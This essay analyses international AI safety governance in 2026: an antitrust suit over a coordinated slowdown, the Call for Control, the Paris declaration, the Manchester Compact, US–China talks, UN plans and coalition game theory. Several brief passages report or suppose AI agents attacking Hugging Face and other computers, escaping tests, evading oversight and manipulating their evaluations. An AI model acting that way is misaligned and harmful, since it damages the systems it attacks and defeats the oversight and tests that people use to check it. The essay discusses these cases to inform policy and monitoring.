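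Amodei asked for more than this. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They may have been talking about different things. A company can admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement, and it can probably help design a common test, but a joint cap on training is much riskier. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

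Antitrust enforcers have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two senior enforcers from the Biden administration, also saw no need for special treatment. Kanter said that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Companies cannot tell from these remarks whether they may join an agreed pause.

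Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the agencies decide. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so made their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite Amodei's essay, his rivals' supportive replies the same day, and the employees' statement from July. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

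The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement. Praising an essay is not obviously a promise to follow it, and rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But the suit could make developers more cautious even if it fails, because a company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damages. In the modified game, this risk adds to the 3 that a developer loses even when everyone else adopts. If it adds more than 1, the agreement is no longer worthwhile for any developer.

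### Who gains from the rules

Ferguson suspects that the companies want to make it harder for new competitors to challenge them. The day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write them under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has also called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel.

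Established companies could gain in several ways. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when competitors may sell their models. Testing also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A review that costs $20 million takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent from one that earns $200 million. A slowdown would also give challengers less chance to overtake the leaders. And a standard that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could exclude those who let the public download their models.

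The companies behind the planned authority also have financial ties to one another. Google's parent, Alphabet, invests in Anthropic, so it could profit from rules that favoured either company. Cohere, one of the founders' critics, has interests too, since it competes with all three and would like to avoid rules written by its larger rivals.

Hassabis's plan addresses some of this. Start-ups would pay nothing for testing, and independent experts could outvote the industry on the board. But the exemption ends when a company reaches the frontier, which is when it begins to threaten the leaders. It is also unclear whether the planned authority will keep the independent majority now that the government is no longer involved.

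Supporters can also reply that the leading developers are asking to bear these costs themselves. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in late November the heads of both companies renewed their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. Pausing gives a company no obvious advantage over its rivals. But the companies made these decisions separately, as even the plaintiffs in California accept, and a company can favour a rule for honest reasons and still profit from it.

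Competition may make AI safer, as the European Union's antitrust chief argued in September, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Customers can leave a developer whose models misbehave, and a developer with many rivals cannot easily hide a weakness that the others have fixed. This works for faults that customers notice before the damage is done. Competition gives developers much less reason to wait when the risk is a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and someone would still have to decide how long they should wait. Gomez's complaint is strongest if the three largest companies alone make that decision. It would be much weaker if smaller developers had votes, outsiders held the majority and a public authority could overrule the result, but each of these changes would make the coalition slower to form.

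## The case for a coalition of middle powers

Countries other than the United States could provide the public authority that checks the developers. Most states have no frontier developer, but criminals can use an American or Chinese model to attack their hospitals and ministries, and a catastrophe would spread beyond the country where it began. Supporters of a middle-power coalition want these states to write rules together now, without waiting for the United States or China, and to let both join later.

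Dependence on American models gives middle powers another reason to act. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 because the Trump administration had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models. According to the Associated Press's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France was glad that American officials saw the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He urged the wealthy democracies to regulate together and promised more money for French AI in case that effort failed.

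The British government says it is already dealing with the risks. In late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government was treating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports his claim that the national cyber centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and investigators have not established who attacked the department.

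### What middle powers could pool

Franklin (2026) argues that the rift between the United States and its allies gives middle powers more room to act. China had good reason to distrust Western governments that sided with Washington on almost every military and economic question, and may listen to them more now that they do so less often. Franklin proposes that middle powers impose mandatory rules on every model that operates in their territory, as the European Union has begun to do, so that developers must comply to keep their customers there. Middle powers could also bring the United States and China into practical talks about preparing for AI incidents and recognising when risks are becoming unacceptable.

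Those talks would lead to American membership only after four steps. The middle powers would have to agree on guardrails, and China would have to accept them. Americans who favour safety could then argue that guardrails do not ruin a country's competitiveness, and the administration that follows Trump's might join. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole sequence would have a one-in-sixteen chance. Franklin admits that much of the argument rests on hope, and also sees a reasonable chance of critical advances in AI before Trump leaves office. Market rules avoid both difficulties, because a developer that wants to sell in a market has to obey its rules whatever the developer's own government thinks.

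Middle powers can also pool their products and expertise. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) calls national self-reliance in AI an illusion and recommends small coalitions whose members each supply a different part of the supply chain, such as chipmaking machines or purified silicon. States too weak to bargain alone could then bargain as a group. But suppliers that restrict exports can lose their leverage if buyers start making the goods themselves. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building its own industry.

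Some governments have begun to cooperate in pairs. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers agreed to explore wider access to computing capacity and joint work on frontier models designed to be safe from the start. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defence, AI security and international governance.

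### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a much larger initiative on 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. In a short text, they ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

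The official list of signatories in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both Finland's president and its prime minister signing. Press reports give different totals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission, while InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counts 22 countries.

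France, Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China are not on the launch-day list. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but her signature does not commit the governments of France, Italy or Poland, none of which signed. Signatories outside Europe include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

It was easy to gather a broad group of signatories because they mostly call on others to act. The text is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown. According to InfoCom, Stubb wants to build enough momentum for the United States and China to join, and thinks that some safeguards would benefit both countries. He would like a body similar to the International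 Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that have doubts about the United Nations. Støre sees the Group of Seven and the Group of Twenty as more focused forums for continuing the talks.

Most of the 20 states have no frontier developer, so mandatory testing would cost their companies very little. For the same reason, their agreement protects nobody until they require testing for models sold in their markets or persuade the developers' home governments to require it.

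### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, for talks that ended with a declaration also known as the Paris Call. He got some of the developers to sign it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) relays the French presidency's claim that the declaration was the first to combine company commitments with a coordinated international response. This claim needs some qualification because the declaration mentions the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. The newer element is that heads of government and chief executives signed a single document that gives each group separate duties.

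The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) summarises an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office that leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the three governments may have confirmed after the announcement.

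BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers appear on neither list. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the European Union had no official representative there, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. Germany, the largest economy that signed the Call, is not on the Paris lists.

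The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. A promise limited to released models would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Both companies have now signed the text. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law must settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers and governments both promise to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository.

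The demand for testing became weaker once the developers had to agree to the wording. The Call for Control would make testing mandatory. The Paris developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets in a few evaluators could sign this without changing anything. The developers also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the effect of that promise depends on what those authorities require. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the most important authorities are American, and the United States has not signed.

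Governments may also apply the common framework in different ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment while stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain stayed out of the Call for Control, perhaps because it was preparing its own initiative. Speaking at the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He offered Britain as an "honest broker". According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), his model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial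 crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into effect.

He gave more detail on 30 November. Under what he calls the Manchester Compact, people would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI would serve the public, for instance in medicine. He hopes leaders will agree on it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was due to publish proposed technical standards before the Group of Twenty's December 2026 meeting in Florida. Al Bayan reports that the government also wants to share the institute's expertise with other states so that they can evaluate models without relying on the developers.

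Britain has to decide whether it wants a coalition of the willing or an agreement of the whole Group of Twenty. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, cites one person familiar with the government's discussions who favours something close to a coalition of the willing. Another says success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. But the article also says Burnham needs the approval of the United States and China. If he insists on having both, either country can weaken the text, which is the problem small coalitions are supposed to avoid.

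Both outcomes have precedents. The United States stayed away from the Group of Twenty's 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration that covered AI, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. In September 2026, by contrast, every member endorsed the American government's Carolina Principles, which urge a light touch and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles are not binding, as Eastland notes in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, all members of the Group of Twenty, therefore supported both the principles and a call to explore an international institution for AI in the same month. Burnham's plan conflicts less with the principles than that call does, because existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute could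 do the assessments.

Britain has also courted the developers. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended a reception where King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One of the principles is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so Google committed to much less by attending than it would have by signing in Paris.

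### A European call for a global pact

On 1 December, ministers from the European Union met in Brussels and called for closer international cooperation on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which also draws on Politico's reporting, says that Hungary's technology minister wanted the Union to take a common position and initiate an international agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, similar to Amodei's proposal in September. France's minister said that Europe should play an important part in shaping safety frameworks, and Estonia's stressed the need for a global understanding of risks such as AI propaganda and autonomous weapons.

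The ministers had not agreed on what a pact should contain. Poland's representative talked about investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, while Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up with the leaders in building advanced models. EU heads of government will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

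The German minister's wish raises a problem for the whole case. Middle powers find it easy to favour strict standards while American companies bear the cost. If middle powers build frontier developers of their own, they will bear more of that cost and may become less keen on strict standards. Canada, which signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

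### What the three initiatives link to safety

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published 21 September 2026 | Signed 9 November 2026 | British proposal, for agreement in November 2027 |
| Signatories | 20 states and the European Commission | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list | None yet |
| Main absentees | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta | Not yet known |
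| Obligations | Requests to companies, governments and United Nations members | Separate promises by developers and governments | Human control, transparency, independent assessment, public benefit |
| Enforcement | None | Left to national authorities | Undecided |
| Paired with safety | Wider access to expertise and AI's benefits | Legal certainty for companies | Uses in science and medicine, British testing expertise |

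The last row shows what each text offers alongside safety. None of these pairings is full issue-linkage, because nobody has said that a state would lose access to British expertise if it ignored the compact, or that a developer would lose legal certainty if it refused an evaluator. The offers may make the texts more attractive, but they give nobody a reason to keep a promise that becomes burdensome.

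The United States controls the concession that middle powers most want, which is access to advanced American AI models. After the June restrictions, the Group of Seven discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies this access (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Middle powers could offer to adopt common security standards in return for reliable access, but Washington could also make access depend on their dropping rules that it dislikes. Macron's counter-threat is that nobody will buy American AI if Washington can switch it off at any moment.

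### Penalties now, or shared reports first

Critics think these texts repeat a familiar mistake. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris declaration, but it would never work with "no teeth" and no regulators to follow up. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the Call for Control because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. He would rather have the European Union and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

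Governments cannot punish a breach of a shared standard until they agree on how to recognise one. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at each of two companies. One reports a serious loss of control and the other records a software fault. A regulator comparing the two records would conclude that the first company was more dangerous, and a fine would punish it for being honest. If both had to classify the incident the same way, the comparison would be fair. The Paris declaration's plans for common evaluation methods and incident categories address this problem. Companies may also share more at the start if reporting an incident does not lead to a fine.

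This is a reason to start with reports, but not to stop there. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's announcement included no sanctions and no timetable for carrying out the Paris commitments. Spielkamp's proposal does not have to wait for those commitments to be carried out. A prosecutor can investigate a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers while diplomats are still working out what an incident report should contain.

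Shared reports could also help the developers' coalition. But it needs almost every frontier developer to join, and reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would reveal nothing about what Google and Meta were doing.

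## The case for a United States–China bargain or a universal body

No Chinese developer signed the Paris declaration, and none is helping to build the planned standards authority. Some critics think a coalition without Chinese developers cannot work. They want a bargain between the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier developers, because they believe neither country will slow down while it fears that the other is racing ahead. Other critics object to any small group and want a universal body in which the states exposed to the harm help write the rules. They would object even more to a deal between the United States and China than to a small coalition, since it would leave out almost every other country.

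### Restraint without trust

If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the United States could lose its lead in what may be the century's most important technology. China runs the same risk if it restrains its companies while American ones continue in secret. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls this the central problem with slowing AI down. Amodei left China to the last of his three steps, but Wagman suspects the first two may depend on that last one.

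Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force. She does not expect the two governments to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. She proposes that they negotiate only about such dangers and agree on warning signs instead of a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. These signs might include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified steps before reaching it.

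Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She asks only that cheating be detectable and the penalty large enough to make compliance the better choice. In the game with eight players, holding out is worth 6 more than adopting. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a cheater, the penalty would have to exceed 12 to deter cheating, and if they had a one-in-four chance, it would have to exceed 24. No court can impose a penalty like that on a great power. The most likely punishment is that the other side resumes its own development. This hurts the cheater only if the other side finds out early enough to catch up, which is a good reason to act on early signs of cheating.

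The country in the lead would usually reach a warning sign first and then have to pause while its rival caught up. For now that country is the United States, so it would probably want something in return.

### A pause that depends on an audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a formal agreement with a similar brake, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Auditors would examine any model above the threshold, along with its developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developers that satisfied the auditors could continue, so the United States and China would have to give up less than under a ban.

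Computing power is a convenient trigger because inspectors can detect and measure it, but there is little agreement on the threshold. Scholefield and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, with their co-author Martin, found international proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a Biden administration executive order used 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest proposal. The choice affects who must take part. Few developers can afford to train at the top of this range, and the United States and China could supervise most of them. A low threshold would also catch developers in many other countries, which a bargain between the two would not cover. Any threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

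The audits are harder to get right than the threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Rewording a prompt can change a result considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence that it is safe. When a test is inconclusive, a developer can continue under Righetti's approach but must stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Inconclusive tests would be common at first, and if one forced a country's leading company to stop, its government might well accuse the auditors of favouring the rival country.

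### What rivals can research together

Each side is more likely to accept an audit if it helped to develop the method. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such joint work. Safety research can make models more capable, as training them on human feedback did, and a rival may gain more from this than the country in the lead. Joint work can also expose secrets. For instance, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involves information that governments guard closely. A dishonest partner could also hide a weakness in infrastructure that the two sides build together.

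They conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals: methods of verifying what an AI developer is doing, and shared protocols for safety work. These are also what Wagman's pact and the conditional treaty need most.

Nuclear cooperation during the Cold War is a somewhat encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries would benefit from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The two governments later tested nuclear verification methods together. AI safety may not have a component that is as easy to separate from the rest of the technology.

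American and Chinese scientists already collaborate often. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held one dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

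### The dialogue that began in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side has a reason to disclose little.

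Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of talks in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Expectations for the summit that month were low. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

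The two governments nevertheless announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except on the dialogue's name and the date of the next exchange. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the State Council's English text kept the old one. More importantly, neither government promised to test, delay or withhold a model.

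A warning channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

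Bessent was more ambitious before Trump and Xi met again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

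Xi and Trump met on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The Shenzhen talks did produce one spoken understanding. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear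 weapons, but it places no requirements on the companies that develop frontier models.

The governments scheduled the promised exchange for 27 November, but it is unclear what, if anything, it produced. United Daily News reports that officials prepared it within the existing trade talks, so the people discussing AI safety also negotiate tariffs. They could in principle trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. But a trade dispute could also end the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

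Supporters of small coalitions can reply that the bargain these critics want is not available. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a government that waits for Washington and Beijing to agree will wait a long time, and developers will face no shared limits in the meantime. A coalition could also build some of what a later bargain would need. Wagman herself thinks Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide part of the technical infrastructure.

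The reply does not remove the fear of losing the race. An evaluator inside an American company cannot tell Washington what a Chinese company is doing, and the chip controls that are supposed to preserve America's lead also make talks with China harder.

### Rules written by those at risk

Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, criticized Amodei's coalition of democracies, but much of his criticism would apply equally to a deal between two great powers. An engineered disease would also spread to countries outside either agreement. Ryan thinks excluding those countries would particularly harm a coalition of democracies, because shutting out people who must live with its rules weakens its claim to democratic legitimacy.

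Ryan prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which were open to rivals as well as friends. He also considers an awkward precedent, the collapse of a decade of negotiation in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification for AI early.

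He proposes four steps:

1. The United Nations General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. Experts would use the experience of arms control to design verification that works between rivals with little trust.
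4. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

The General Assembly could begin the first three without American or Chinese support. The fourth would give an international body power over American and Chinese companies, which seems unlikely to work unless both governments agree.

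Poor states have much weaker defences. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to United Nations figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, would buy a model only if there were a way to cut it off in an emergency. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that she also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A developer could easily avoid such terms by giving up sales in Barbados, but this would be much harder if many countries demanded them together.

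### The United Nations timetable

Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states there to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes a plan to make national systems compatible through comparable assessments and common terms, rather than identical rules everywhere.

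The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal with no firm funding. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI expertise, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the money and the support.

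The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support before the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safeguards that would start with comparable test methods and reports of incidents that cross borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A convention would still have to settle whether one country must accept another's evaluations, and whether an international body could enforce anything.

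Guterres argues that the United Nations has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. A club of frontier states would have invited few of them.

Yet including countries in talks does not guarantee their trust. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, and wondered whether it would become another non-proliferation treaty. They saw that treaty, Ryan's model of a legitimate institution, as unfair. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now, but these countries will probably judge a universal body partly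 by whether it gives them access to AI.

Supporters of small coalitions reply that universal talks take too long. United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit negotiators extended the Geneva talks to 2028. A small group could be using a common test years before a convention took effect. A coalition can also give outsiders a say in its decisions, for example through the board seats that Trager and colleagues propose for states without frontier developers. Since Guterres wants compatible national systems, a test that a few states had already tried could become part of his framework.

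Macron made a more forceful case for starting small in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This condition would give the declaration some of the force it lacks. But Macron would still have to answer Ryan's objection, because the condition would also impose the signatories' principles on companies from countries that had no part in writing them.

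## Whether a small coalition holds together

Every proposal for starting small assumes that the founders will stay in the coalition while outsiders do better. In the game with eight players, three players who adopt the standard each gain 2, and the five who hold out each gain 12. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out a two-part test that economists who study environmental treaties use to judge whether such a group can last. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. The test comes from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, whose members face a similar temptation to leave because a company outside the cartel gets the high price without limiting its own sales.

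A coalition that passes both parts of the test is self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts without a higher authority to enforce it. No court can order a state to join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually withdraw after giving notice, so a treaty has to pass this test to survive.

### Why three players stay and a fourth keeps out

Suppose the players first decide whether to join the coalition, and the members then decide together whether to adopt. Outsiders decide alone and never adopt. If a coalition of *k* members adopts, each member gains 4*k* and loses 10, so the members adopt only if there are at least three.

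If one of the three leaves, the other two stop adopting, because continuing would now leave them worse off. The player that left would then get nothing instead of 2, so no member has a reason to leave. A fourth player that joined would receive 16 and give up 10, for a net gain of 6, but it already gets 12 outside, so it stays out. The coalition of three therefore passes both parts of the test.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If adopting costs a player *c* and gives every player a benefit of *b*, with *c* larger than *b*, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. Here *c*/*b* is 10/4, or 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

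A coalition of all eight fails the test. Each member gains 22 but would get 28 by leaving, because the other seven would still gain 18 each and so would keep the standard. The seven could threaten to abandon the standard if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because each would lose 18 by doing so. The same threat works in a coalition of three only because the two remaining members would prefer to abandon the standard.

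The theory does not predict which three players will join, and each would rather be one of the five that stay out. A government or developer that expects a coalition to form without it has a reason to wait for others to start one.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Barrett (1994) studied the problem with two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In the second, countries play a repeated game and can renegotiate the agreement as they go. In both models, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

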